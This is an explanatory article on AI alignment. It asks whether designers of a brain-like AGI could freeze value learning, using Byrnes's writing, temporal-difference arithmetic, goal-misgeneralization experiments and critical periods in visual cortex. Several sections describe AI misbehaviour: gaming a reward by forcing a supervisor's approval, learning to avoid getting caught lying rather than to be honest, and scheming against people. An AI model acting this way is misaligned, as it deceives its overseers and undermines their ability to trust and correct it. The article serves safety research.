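# Switching off reward and value learning at set stages of an AGI's development

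## How a brain-like AGI would learn its values, and what can be switched off

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical kind of AI that could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like AGI would learn by the same principles as the human brain. On one reading of the neuroscience, those principles amount to reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives a number that scores how things are going (the reward), and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. The designers write the rule that computes the reward, but the agent gradually learns what to want from the rewards it gets.

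Brains learn some things better at certain ages. A critical period is a limited time in which experience strongly shapes a circuit, and after which the effect is hard to reverse. A sensitive period is a weaker version of this. Some researchers ask whether the designers of a brain-like AGI should build in something comparable. They might let the agent learn its values for a while and then stop, allow such learning only in certain situations, or suspend it while the agent reasons about its own reward. None of this has been tested on a brain-like AGI, because nobody has built one. Discussion of these options therefore relies on neuroscience, results on current AI systems, and a good deal of argument.

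### Two subsystems in one brain

Much of the argument comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, part 3, *Two subsystems*, he divides the brain by whether its parts "learn from scratch". A part that learns from scratch initially produces signals as useless to the animal as noise, and becomes useful only by learning during the animal's lifetime. He estimates that more than 90% of the human brain learns this way, including the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum, and calls this portion the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on genetically specified circuitry. He calls it the Steering Subsystem because one of its jobs is to send the signals that train the Learning Subsystem.

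Reward is the most important of those signals. According to Byrnes, human and squirrel cortexes run roughly similar learning algorithms. He explains, in what he admits is a simplification, that humans learn to seek social status and squirrels learn to bury nuts because their brainstems reward different things. The innate drives in the Steering Subsystem therefore serve as the reward function, which is the fixed circuitry, or in an AI the fixed code, that scores what is happening as good or bad. An explicit goal, such as getting out of debt, is separate from the reward function and develops from the innate drives together with what the person has learned about money.

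The Steering Subsystem has to react to thoughts involving concepts it does not contain. An essay on Byrnes's work in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The shame depends on a reaction in the Steering Subsystem, but the hypothalamus contains no concept of "scientist" or "colleague". Those concepts are in the learned part of the brain, and the genes cannot specify in advance which neurons will hold them. Byrnes proposes that circuits he calls Thought Assessors connect the two subsystems. Each one learns to predict one reaction of the Steering Subsystem from whatever the person is thinking. One predicts tears, another goosebumps, and another how good or bad the thought is overall. The last of these acts as what reinforcement learning calls a value function, a learned estimate of how good a thought,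 plan or situation is. A brain-like AGI's desires would be in its value function.

The programmers of a brain-like AGI could design its reward function however they liked, but they could not simply write "care about human welfare" into it, because the AGI's concept of human welfare would be stored without a label in a huge body of learned data.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the agent's learning as two separate algorithms. The first builds the world-model, the agent's beliefs about how things are and what leads to what. The second updates the value function from reward. Hearing that the capital of Uganda is Kampala changes a person's world-model but not her desires. If she tries a new activity and finds it very pleasant, she acquires a new desire. The separation is not complete, since new beliefs can change decisions even when desires stay the same.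 For example, a person who likes coffee and learns that the café has moved will walk down a different street.

This account is one researcher's synthesis, and the Asterisk essay, which is sympathetic to it, calls it "far from validated in its details". The main dispute is over whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, part 2, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes cites evidence that structures below the cortex control most of what newborns do, and he counts the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly among his supporters. He lists most evolutionary psychologists, including Steven Pinker, as opponents who hold that evolution equips the cortex with inborn cognitive modules. He finds it surprisingly hard to tell how mainstream his view is. If his opponents are right, some human values may depend less on rewarded experience than he thinks, and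 human development would be a poorer guide to what an AGI would keep or lose when its value learning stopped.

Byrnes's account of the brain also matters for AI safety only if developers build AGI that learns in a brain-like way. They do not train today's large language models this way, as the Asterisk essay points out, and if those models prove sufficient for general intelligence, the account would be of little use.

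### The update rule

The usual candidate for the second algorithm is temporal-difference (TD) learning. In the textbook by Sutton and Barto, *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* presents it as the most central and novel idea in the field. Its distinctive feature is that it corrects one estimate partly by means of another, without waiting for the final outcome. In its simplest form it takes two lines:

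error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

V(now) ← V(now) + α × error

V(now) is the current estimate of how good the present situation is, V(next) is the estimate for the situation that follows, and r is the reward received in between. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The error is positive if things turn out better than estimated, which raises V(now), and negative if they turn out worse, which lowers it. The learning rate α sets how far V(now) moves each time.

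In a hypothetical one-step task, an agent presses a lever, receives a reward of 1, and the trial ends. Nothing follows the lever press, so V(next) is 0 and the error is r − V. If α is 0.1 and V starts at 0, the error on the first trial is 1 and V rises to 0.10. On the second trial, the error is 0.90 and V rises to 0.19. Each trial closes a tenth of the remaining gap between V and the reward, so after n trials V = 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.90 after 22 trials.

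How closely the brain follows this rule is unsettled. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, describe the discovery that the activity of midbrain dopamine neurons is strikingly similar to the error term above. They rank the resulting hypothesis among the most influential in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, call TD learning the dominant framework but note that some of its predictions conflict with experimental results.

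One such conflict is over whether the number of trials matters. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports that the learning rate in mice grows in proportion to the time between rewards, so over a fixed period the mice learned the same amount however many pairings of cue and reward they experienced. "Twenty-two trials" may therefore not be a meaningful quantity for a brain, though it is for an AGI whose programmers wrote the TD rule into it.

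### Three controls that are easy to confuse

Suppose the designers are happy with the agent's value for the lever after trial 22 and want to stop there. They could set the reward to zero, freeze the value function by setting its learning rate to zero, or anchor it by adding a penalty that discourages movement away from the old value without forbidding it. Any of these might be called "switching off value learning". The table shows what each does to V over 22 further trials in which the lever gives no reward. For the anchor, it assumes that the penalty pulls V back towards 0.90 as strongly as the absence of reward pulls it towards zero.

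| Control | What happens on each trial | V after 22 more trials |
|---|---|---|
| Reward at zero, learning still on | V ← V + 0.1 × (0 − V) | about 0.09 |
| Learning rate at zero (freeze) | V ← V + 0 × error | 0.90 |
| Penalty on change (anchor) | V ← V + 0.1 × [(0 − V) + (0.90 − V)] | about 0.45 |

Switching off reward while learning continues erases a learned value, because the learning rule uses a reward of zero and moves V towards it. Psychologists call the corresponding fading of a learned response extinction. Switching off learning preserves the value. With the anchor, V ends up between these two outcomes, at a point that depends on the strength of the penalty.

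Cutting the reward does not even prevent new values from forming, so it cannot hold the agent's values still. Suppose a corridor leads to the lever in the example, γ is 0.9, and the agent first walks down the corridor just after the designers have set the reward to zero. The lever still has a value of 0.90, so the error for the corridor is 0 + 0.9 × 0.90 − 0 = 0.81, and the corridor's value rises from 0 to about 0.08. It reaches roughly 0.31 by the ninth pass and only then fades along with the lever's. The corridor gains value without any reward because TD learning builds estimates out of other estimates, in this case the lever's old value.

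The timing also matters, because if the reward is zero from the beginning, the AGI has no learned values that could fade or spread. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns by reinforcement. If its reward function always returned 0, it would produce random outputs for ever.

Sometimes erasure does no harm. Byrnes thinks an AGI would probably need an innate drive for curiosity early in training, when it knows nothing, and that its designers could probably turn the drive off later. By then, an agent trying to invent a better solar cell would have learned that seeking out information helps, and would keep doing it as a means to an end. Under the update rule, exploring keeps its value after its own reward stops because it now leads to other rewards. Concern for people who can offer the agent nothing in return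 leads to no other reward, so it could be erased when its own reward stops.

Designers could also get the same effect as a freeze by suppressing the error signal and leaving the reward and the learning rate unchanged. Something like this seems to happen in songbirds. According to the Asterisk essay, when a young bird practises alone, its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note moves closer to its tutor's song or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals and the song stays as it is. This is a natural example of a gate, meaning any rule that determines when reward arrives or when learning may change the value function. It shows that a brain can switch such learning off for a particular occasion, but because song is a motor skill, the example is weak evidence about desires.

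This kind of freeze applies only to the value function. Byrnes rules out freezing the algorithm that learns how the world works, because an AGI would have to keep learning this to get anything important done. A frozen agent would keep discovering facts and making new plans, but would judge them by the values it had when the freeze began.

The end of a critical period is more like switching off value learning than switching off reward. Byrnes interprets sensitive periods as developmental changes in settings such as the learning rate, which may differ from one part of the cortex to another. When a critical period closes, the circuit's plasticity (the capacity of its connections to change with experience) falls, but the circuit largely keeps what it has already learned.

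### Two ways for learned values to go wrong

Designers would want any of these controls because an agent may learn values they did not intend. This can happen in two quite different ways.

Specification gaming means scoring well on the reward function in ways its designers did not intend. If approval from a human supervisor is part of the reward, an AGI could raise its score by forcing the supervisor to approve. In such a case, the reward function works as written, and the fault lies in what the designers wrote.

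In goal misgeneralization, an agent learns values that fit the rewards it has received but lead it to pursue the wrong goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) reported the first experimental demonstrations. In one, the researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then placed it at random, the agent still dodged obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

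This failure differs from ordinary malfunction because the agent still acts competently. Langosco and colleagues define it as a case where the agent earns little reward in the new setting but still appears to pursue some goal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning to any learning system, and adds the condition that the system must have been capable of achieving the intended goal.

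A second game in the same experiments shows how a means can become a goal. The agent needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave it reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys brought no reward.

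The CoinRun agent also illustrates a problem with freezing a value function. It had a learned critic, which estimated value, and a learned actor, which chose actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different proxies for the coin: the actor had learned to move in a certain direction, while the critic had learned to value a certain location. Freezing the critic would have preserved its mistaken goal and left the actor with a different mistaken goal. In Byrnes's proposed design, the value function controls behaviour more directly, because the agent keeps or drops each thought according to how good it seems, but nobody has tested this.

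In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes connects specification gaming and goal misgeneralization to the learning rate. He calls it over-sculpting when an agent's desires are updated too much towards its reward function, and under-sculpting when they are updated too little. Specification gaming happens when the designers allow updates that make the desires worse, and goal misgeneralization happens when desires that needed an update never get one.

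## Whether to stop value learning at all

If over-sculpting comes from too much updating, an obvious remedy is to stop updating the agent's desires before they fit the reward function too well. Byrnes examined this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (August 2025). He thinks stopping could help with specification gaming but would create other problems, and he ends without a plan. He bases this on reasoning about how the update rule behaves.

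The update rule reinforces whatever earns reward, whether or not the designers meant to reward it. Once an AGI had raised its score by forcing its supervisor to approve, each further update would strengthen its desire to do so again. Byrnes doubts that anyone can write a reward function for "support human well-being" without flaws of this kind. Other things being equal, the longer the updates run, the more the agent will exploit those flaws. Designers who try to prevent this should expect failures they did not foresee.

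Freezing value learning would let the designers choose when it ends. Machine-learning researchers call this early stopping when they do it to ordinary models. A freeze might make the agent less capable, because some skills are habits built up by reward. Byrnes expects the loss to be tolerable, because an agent that works mostly by foresight and planning needs few new desires. If it did need some, the designers could probably keep them too weak to outweigh the desires that matter for safety.

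### Honesty, or not getting caught

An example with invented numbers shows when a freeze works and when it fails. An agent reports to a supervisor and receives a reward of 1 unless the supervisor catches it lying, in which case it receives 0. The designers wanted honesty, but the reward depends only on not being caught. The agent's value function adds one weight if an act is honest and another if the act goes uncaught. Both weights start at zero.

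At first the agent lies badly and the supervisor catches every lie, so early training contains only honest acts and caught lies. A caught lie has neither feature, so the agent values it at 0, receives 0, and learns nothing. The agent learns only from honest acts, which have both features, so each error changes both weights. If both weights change at the same rate, they stop at 0.5 each, because their sum then equals the reward of 1.

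Now the agent can tell a lie that nobody will detect. Its value function assigns 0.5 to the lie and 1.0 to an honest act. If the lie also brings a side benefit worth 0.2 to the agent, the total is 0.7, and a frozen agent stays honest. But if the weight on "not caught" had grown nine times faster than the other weight, it would have stopped at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The same lie, with its side benefit, would then be worth 1.1, and the frozen agent would tell it.

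| Learner | Weight on "honest" | Weight on "not caught" | Honest act | Undetected lie, with the extra 0.2 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates, frozen after early training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 | honest |
| "Not caught" nine times faster, frozen after early training | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | lies |
| Either learner, never frozen | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | lies |

The last row shows where both learners end up if updating continues and some lies go undetected. The agent expects an undetected lie to earn only the weight on "not caught", but it earns 1, so that weight rises. The agent then expects too much from its next honest act, and the correction lowers both weights. This repeats until "not caught" has all the weight and "honest" has none. An agent that prefers honesty would tell undetected lies only rarely, when it tried something at random, so the shift could take a long time,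 but no experience in this example would reverse it.

The agent stays honest as long as its weight on "honest" is larger than the side benefit of lying. With equal learning rates of 0.1, that weight passes 0.2 on the third honest act. If undetected lies later begin to alternate with honest acts, the weight falls back below 0.2 after 26 such pairs. Designers who stopped the agent's learning between those two points would have an agent that stays honest when the side benefit of lying is 0.2 or less. A lie worth 0.6 would tempt even the agent with equal weights. For the agent that learned "not caught" nine times faster, the weight on "honest" never rises above 0.1, so there is no good time to stop its learning.

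The designers also could not distinguish the two agents by their early training, because both value honest acts at 1 and caught lies at 0, and both predict every reward correctly.

### Why one global stop is too crude

The textbook explanation of why early stopping works on ordinary models assumes that a simple process generates the data and random noise blurs them. The model learns the simple pattern first and fits the noise later, so stopping in between gives a better model. Other standard remedies for overfitting rely on a similar assumption. Weight decay keeps shrinking a model's parameters, and dropout disables random parts of the model during training. The corresponding hope for AGI is that what the designers want is the simple pattern, that loopholes in the reward function are the noise, and that the agent will learn them in that order. Byrnes finds this kind of thinking in *Alignment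 by Default*, a 2020 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who suggested that adding noise might steer an AI towards actual human values and away from a more complicated model of how people had collected its training data.

Byrnes sees no reason why the intended desire should be simpler than the unintended one. For example, "don't be misleading" and "don't get caught being misleading" both require the agent to keep track of what another person believes, so neither is obviously simpler. He is fairly sure that the agent would learn the second one first, because getting caught immediately and visibly annoys the other person. In that case the value function is wrong from its first update, and stopping earlier only makes the wrong desire weaker. The other remedies do no better if they don't change the balance between the two desires. In the earlier example, shrinking both weights by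 the same proportion at each step would keep their ratio at one to nine.

He returned to the point in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). If an AGI first won people's approval by ethical means, and only later by deception, a well-timed freeze could lock in the good motives. But he doubts that sincere goodness would come first. Seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest, because the agent has to predict how people react, and they react to how it seems.

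This is a guess about the order of learning, though the CoinRun result fits it fairly well. The training rewards did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, so stopping that agent's training earlier would probably not have helped.

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* disputes how the motive to deceive would arise. The commenter thinks an AGI would mislead people because it had worked out that undetected deception served its other goals, whether or not it had learned to care about getting caught for its own sake. Byrnes answers that both can happen, just as a runner may avoid stubbing a toe because it would slow her down in a marathon and also because it hurts. If the commenter is right about the main route, a freeze protects less than the arithmetic implies. The AGI would plan its deception using its world-model, which keeps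 improving after the freeze, and a fixed liking for honesty may be one more obstacle to plan around. The commenter compares this to someone whose quickest way to work leads through a foul-smelling passage. That person can wear a mask, and disliking the smell gives them no reason not to.

Byrnes concludes that designers would have to choose which updates to prevent. They might let the agent form new desires indefinitely but cap their strength, so that none could compete with one the designers had put in by hand. Or they might allow updates only in certain situations, as he thinks happens with human compassion. Either way, the designers must decide which updates to trust, which is much harder than choosing when to stop the learning.

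### What a freeze leaves behind

Byrnes sees two problems with the desires that remain if the designers stop value learning at what looks like a good moment. He considers one of them minor.

The minor one is path-dependence, meaning that what the agent ends up wanting depends on the order in which it learned things. An agent that has been updated for long enough will want roughly what its reward function scores highly. That may be dangerous, but people can read the reward function in advance and think about which strategies it would favour. They will not foresee every strategy, just as nobody can predict the next move of a strong chess program. Continued learning also wipes out many accidents of history. Replying to another commenter, Byrnes points out that a mouse which has learned to expect cheese after a certain smell will generally unlearn this quite quickly once the cheese stops coming,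 whatever happened when it was young.

Stopping value learning preserves any accidents that shaped the agent's values. Its final desires may depend on quirks of its learning algorithm, its training environment, or even the random numbers that set its initial parameters. In the honesty example, the two frozen agents had the same reward function and the same experience, and differed only in the learning rate of one weight.

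Byrnes calls the problem minor partly because people could still make some guesses about the outcome, and partly because he is mainly thinking of agents that lock in their own desires. The problem looks more serious for a scheme that ends value learning at a set stage of development, because the AGI would keep whatever values training had produced by then, without anyone having chosen them.

Byrnes worries more about concept shift, which he calls concept extrapolation: a change in what a valued concept refers to as the agent learns more or the world changes. This threatens even a scheme in which the designers choose the value themselves. In 2023, Byrnes described a plan in which designers would search the AGI's world-model for a concept such as "human flourishing", set its value very high by hand, and ensure that this value never faded and no other desire became as strong. He was unenthusiastic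 even then, calling it a plan for "mediocre alignment" in the title, and has since become more pessimistic.

A concept like "human flourishing" is a loose bundle of associations in the agent's world-model, and those associations change as the agent learns. What the agent values can therefore change even if its value function stays fixed. Suppose the agent in the honesty example always keeps its weight of 0.5 on "honest". It first learned the concept from plain true statements. Years later, after it has read a lot of law and advertising, its concept of honesty has stretched to include statements that are literally true but chosen to mislead, and it gives those statements full credit for honesty.

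Parts of a concept can also conflict in new situations. Byrnes gives the example of an AGI that wants to be helpful and respectful of people's wishes, and considers talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith. Doing so fits some of what "helpful" suggests and conflicts with the rest. New technology could produce far stranger cases. A person would think about such a case from several angles, notice how each one feels, and gradually arrive at a view. Those feelings come from innate social drives that are still active.

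A frozen agent has no such check, because its reward function can no longer change its values. Byrnes is unsure what it would do, and thinks this depends on the code. It might settle on a preference more or less at random. It might dislike every option and do nothing. Or it might replace the confused old concept with better ones that start out with no value attached, and so become indifferent to what its designers wanted it to care about.

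He thinks people underestimate this danger because "flourishing", like "helpfulness", largely means "good". When someone asks herself whether a strange future would count as flourishing, she consults her own sense of good and bad, so the concept seems easy to apply to any case she can imagine. An AGI without human social drives would have to judge the same case by its resemblance to earlier ones.

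One solution would be to give the AGI a desire for something so precisely defined that no discovery could change its meaning. Byrnes associates this hope with the researcher Jeremy Gillen and does not think it is doomed. But the desired concept would have to stay precise in any future the AGI could bring about, be safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and help protect the world from other, dangerous AGIs. Byrnes knows of no concept that meets all three conditions.

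Researchers disagree about how bad the results would be. Some expect that an AGI whose concepts had shifted would scheme against people and wipe them out. Others expect it to go wrong gradually, or to bring about a future that is good but less good than it could have been. Byrnes leans towards the first view, but admits that this is "a vibe, without much of a crisp argument underneath it".

A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* objects that an AGI can be both under-sculpted and over-sculpted at once, although the terms suggest a right amount of updating in between. The objection seems right, because an agent frozen halfway through its training may already have learned to exploit a loophole in its reward function and may still depend on concepts that will shift later. Even a well-chosen stopping point does not eliminate either problem.

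### Two dilemmas and a tentative choice

By mid-2026 Byrnes had reduced all this to two dilemmas, which he sets out in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. One, the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", concerns the signals that train an agent's immediate reactions, such as reacting to a thought as good or bad, or as honest or dishonest. If the agent keeps learning from new signals, it runs into Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. New technology will eventually put the agent in situations where the signals no longer match the designers' intentions. If the agent stops learning from the signals, its concepts shift and what it learned earlier no longer means the same thing.

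The "value drift dilemma" concerns what the agent will care about in the long run. If its designers lock in no values, not even that torture is bad, nobody can say what it will want once its knowledge and technology have changed radically. Locking in certain values rules out later moral growth, and those values may still prove brittle under the same changes.

One commenter notes that until the 18th century hardly anyone objected to slavery, including people who saw slaves suffer every day. If the builders of an AGI in 1700 had locked in the values of their time, it would presumably have defended slavery ever since, and they would have considered that a success. Anyone who expects future generations to find similar faults in present values has a reason to avoid a permanent lock. An essay published by Forethought, a research organisation, on handing important decisions over to AIs argues for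 choosing AIs willing to revise their values after careful philosophical reflection over AIs that lock in some version of current human values. The essay treats this as a separate question from whether to hand over decisions at all, so even an opponent of handing over could accept its argument about which AIs to choose.

Byrnes writes that both sides of each dilemma feel unacceptable to him. For a while he kept switching between approaches, ruling each out because of one side or the other. He now thinks this was a mistake, since both dilemmas also apply to human societies and would exist even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he would mostly let the updating continue and leave values unlocked. Human societies already work this way, and he thinks an AGI with foresight could deliberately look after the values that matter to it.

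He also hopes to postpone the worst of the problem. He currently favours, with little confidence, a plan in which the AGI would study the risks from advanced AI and discuss the options with people, but not act on its own in the world. Many of the technologies that might disrupt its values would then arrive only after it had started work on the problem. Some disruption would come anyway, because philosophical reasoning alone can overturn concepts.

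Byrnes's choice is tentative, and the reasons for it are not strong. Human values keep changing, but people change slowly, no single person has much power, and everyone's reward function comes from evolution, whereas an AGI's would come from programmers. Byrnes believes that every reward function in the reinforcement-learning literature so far is so bad for this purpose that no realistic training environment could make up for it. If he is right, continued updating with any of them leads back to over-sculpting, and his preference makes sense only with a much better reward function, which nobody has written. The appeal to the AGI's foresight has a similar gap, because an agent will protect whatever values it has at the time, good or bad.

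A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests a compromise in which the AGI would predict where a change to itself would eventually lead before accepting it. It could then refuse a change that would end in torture, because torture is bad by its present values. The commenter thinks the AGI would need decent initial values and some built-in willingness to defer to people to do this without also defending every accidental preference it started with. The suggestion replaces a fixed rule with the AGI's own judgement, so it would help only if that judgement were already fairly good.

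Byrnes also withdrew part of his earlier case for stopping. In 2025 he had argued that most people would refuse to harm distant strangers for a trivial gain, even if nobody would ever find out, partly because the brain pauses certain updates, so people do not unlearn compassion when the victims are out of sight. He still thinks this was correct, but he no longer sees a general link between pausing updates and kindness. He now says that kindness depends on the reward function responding to the right thing, in this case the belief that someone is suffering. Pausing updates by itself produces things like phobias. Someone terrified of spiders may stay terrified after meeting thousands of harmless ones, because the reaction never gets corrected. So a freeze can preserve a good motive only if something else has already produced it.

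### If morality comes mostly from culture

Much of the worry about concept shift rests on Byrnes's belief that people handle new moral questions by consulting innate drives, which a frozen AGI could not do. Several readers of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* think he overstates the role of these drives. One argues that people learn most of the morality that matters here from culture, through their world-models, and extend it by explicit reasoning. The commenter cites utilitarianism, the view that one should do whatever produces the most well-being for everyone. Hardly anyone held such a view before the 18th century, and it goes against many instincts, yet some people now feel its demands viscerally. This commenter would rather the world were ruled by a being with the morals of Claude Opus, Anthropic's large language model, than by a randomly chosen human.

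Another commenter makes a similar point about new cases, and suspects that after a day's thought, Byrnes's verdict on a possible future would be closer to Claude 4 Opus's than to most people's. The commenter expects people to agree more after very long reflection, because they share innate drives, but is only 70% confident of this. Neither commenter describes a test of these impressions.

Byrnes agrees that today's language models are basically fine, and credits this mainly to their being trained to imitate human writing. He expects AGI to come from an approach that does not imitate people in this way. In his view, people absorb culture only because innate drives make them want to, especially from people they admire. Moral movements differ enormously, but all of them draw on something people already feel, such as compassion or indignation. He had already argued that the models' good judgement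 about strange cases proves little, since the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Still, the first commenter's argument made him suspect that his thinking about the trick had been "kinda wrong".

The language models are weak evidence about freezing for another reason. A deployed model's parameters normally stay fixed until its developers retrain it, so its general knowledge and its values stop changing at the same time. The proposed scheme would fix the values while the knowledge kept growing, perhaps for decades, and a model's good answers about unusual cases today do not test that.

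The cultural view does not clearly favour a freeze either. If people learn most of their morality through their world-models, a frozen AGI could keep learning about morality after its values had stopped changing, and might understand new cases very well. But the first commenter also says that such ideas motivate people only after in-lifetime learning carries them from the world-model into the value function. A freeze switches off that step, so an AGI frozen before it encountered the argument against slavery could learn to explain the argument perfectly without being motivated by it.

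The same commenter doubts that people are much good at truly new moral questions either, and remarks that an ancient Egyptian would probably think present-day morality looks pretty bad. The commenter can think of only one general solution, which is to freeze the concepts along with the values. That would prevent concept shift, but the AGI would also have to stop learning how the world works, an option Byrnes has already ruled out.

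## How critical periods open and close in the brain

Brains stop some of their learning while the rest continues. For example, some connections in the visual cortex settle early in life and hardly change afterwards, but the rest of the cortex keeps learning from the signals they carry.

Most of what neuroscientists know about how critical periods start and end comes from one example, ocular dominance plasticity. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond to both eyes but more strongly to one. Experience can shift this preference early in life, but the same experience has little or no effect in an adult.

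The visual cortex example concerns perception, which in a brain-like AGI would belong to the world-model, not the value function. It can therefore show how a brain stops a circuit from changing, but not whether brains also stop motives from changing.

### Closing one eye

In the early 1960s, the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wanted to know how much the visual cortex depends on experience. Children born with cataracts often still saw poorly after surgeons removed the cataracts. *The Postnatal Development of the Visual Cortex and the Influence of Environment* (Wiesel, 1981) describes how the two imitated cataracts by stitching one of a kitten's eyes shut. The closed eye still received light but could not see shapes, and the open eye served as a comparison.

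After three months with one eye closed, the kittens were blind in that eye, and the fault appeared to lie in the cortex. According to the review *Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation*, over 98% of the neurons that Hubel and Wiesel recorded no longer responded to the closed eye. Closing both eyes from birth did less harm, and more than half of the cells still responded to both. This suggested that competition from the open eye, and not just disuse, had weakened the closed one.

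The effect of closing one eye depended on the kitten's age. Hubel and Wiesel (1970), in *The period of susceptibility to the physiological effects of unilateral eye closure*, reported that kittens become susceptible quite suddenly. A later review, *Treatment of amblyopia in the adult*, puts the start near the beginning of the fourth week and the strongest effects between the sixth and eighth weeks. After the third month, kittens were no longer susceptible.

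Wiesel and his colleagues found a similar decline in macaque monkeys:

| Age when the eye was closed | Length of closure | Effect on the visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 18 months | Most cells respond only to the open eye |
| 10 weeks | 4 months | Strong shift to the open eye, but less than at 2 weeks |
| 1 year | 1 year | Moderate shift |
| 6 years (adult) | 1½ years | No obvious change |

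During a monkey's first six weeks, closing one eye for a few days was enough to substantially shift which eye its cortical neurons responded to. The researchers closed one monkey's eye from day 21 to day 30, then let it use both eyes for four years. The monkey slowly regained some sight in that eye, but its vision there was only about half as sharp as in the other eye, and most of its cortical neurons still did not respond to the eye that had been closed.

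They also tried to reverse the damage by opening the closed eye and closing the good one. When they did this at three or six weeks of age, nearly all the neurons switched to the eye that had been closed first. At one year, the swap had no effect, even after two and a half years. The plasticity that let a bad input do harm had also allowed repair, and both became impossible at the same time. Freezing an AGI's value learning would likewise protect its values from later bad inputs but prevent the repair of any damage already done.

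### What opens the period

In mice, closing one eye can shift the cortex starting about 20 days after birth, roughly a week after the eyes open. The standard explanation is that the period opens when inhibition matures. Inhibitory neurons release a chemical called GABA, which makes other neurons less likely to fire. Fast-firing inhibitory neurons that contain the protein parvalbumin seem to matter most. They connect to the cell bodies of nearby excitatory neurons and can strongly affect whether those neurons fire.

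The main evidence comes from mice that lack GAD65, one of the two enzymes that make GABA. In normal mice, briefly closing one eye shifts the visual cortex's responses toward the open eye. *Local GABA Circuit Control of Experience-Dependent Plasticity in Developing Visual Cortex* (Hensch, Fagiolini and colleagues, 1998) found that this shift did not occur in the mutants unless they received benzodiazepines, sedative drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA. According to the review *From Resilience to Vulnerability*, the closure lasted four days and began between days 25 and 27 after birth.

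LeBlanc and Fagiolini (2011) write in *Autism* that the mutants' visual cortex stays in its early state throughout life, and that the drug can open a critical period of normal length at any age. However, Heimel, van Versendaal and Levelt (2011) note in *The Role of GABAergic Inhibition in Ocular Dominance Plasticity* that researchers could not use the drug to open a second period after the first treatment had ended. They infer that the treatment makes inhibition mature irreversibly.

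Benzodiazepines can also open the period early in normal mice, so that closing an eye between days 15 and 20 causes a shift. Extra BDNF, a growth factor that speeds the development of inhibitory connections, has a similar effect. In another experiment that Heimel and colleagues describe, researchers transplanted immature inhibitory neurons from mouse embryos into young mice. A second period of plasticity appeared when the transplanted cells reached the equivalent of about four weeks after birth. The timing depended on the age of the cells and was the same whether the host had been one day old or ten at the transplant.

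By 2011, Heimel and colleagues were very convinced by the evidence that inhibition opens the critical period, although they could not say how it makes plasticity possible. Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, argue that the period never opens, because vision shapes the cortex from the moment the eyes open. They think the measurements used in earlier studies missed these early changes.

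Each half of the visual cortex receives signals from both the eye on the opposite side of the head and the eye on its own side. When a mouse first opens its eyes, the opposite eye drives almost all the activity, and its connections mature largely without visual experience. Connections from the same-side eye develop later and need good vision through both eyes. If a researcher closes the opposite eye during the first week after the eyes open, that eye's connections mature fairly normally, but those from the open eye don't develop properly. The opposite eye still dominates, as it does in any very young mouse, so a score comparing the two eyes shows no effect.

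Gorzek and Trachtenberg also cite recordings in which excitation and inhibition are already balanced when the eyes open. Animals given a drug early to increase inhibition do not develop some of the normal neurons that combine signals from both eyes, so the drug may do more than start the usual process early. The two researchers think a brief drop in inhibition allows a change to begin, and inhibition makes it last.

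This has not settled the question. A flawed score in the first week does not explain the GAD65 result, because those mice fail to shift at an age when normal mice do. *Astrocyte glucocorticoid receptor signalling restricts neuronal plasticity* (Gegenhuber, Sonoda and colleagues, 2026) still treats parvalbumin cells as the gate that opens the period. But the argument about measurement is a useful warning for anyone monitoring an AGI, because a single summary score can stay constant while experience changes the things it summarises.

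### What closes it

Researchers agree that the critical period closes, and they have found several "brakes", molecules or structures that limit change in the mature cortex. In mice, removing one of these molecules from the adult brain brings plasticity back, which should not happen if plasticity simply wore out with age. In animals that lack one of the brakes, closing an eye in adulthood can still change how the cortex responds to each eye.

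Some brakes are structural and make it harder for connections to grow or retract. The best known are perineuronal nets, meshes of sugars and proteins that form around certain neurons, with holes where other cells connect. In the rodent cortex they mostly surround parvalbumin cells, and in the visual cortex they form as the critical period ends.

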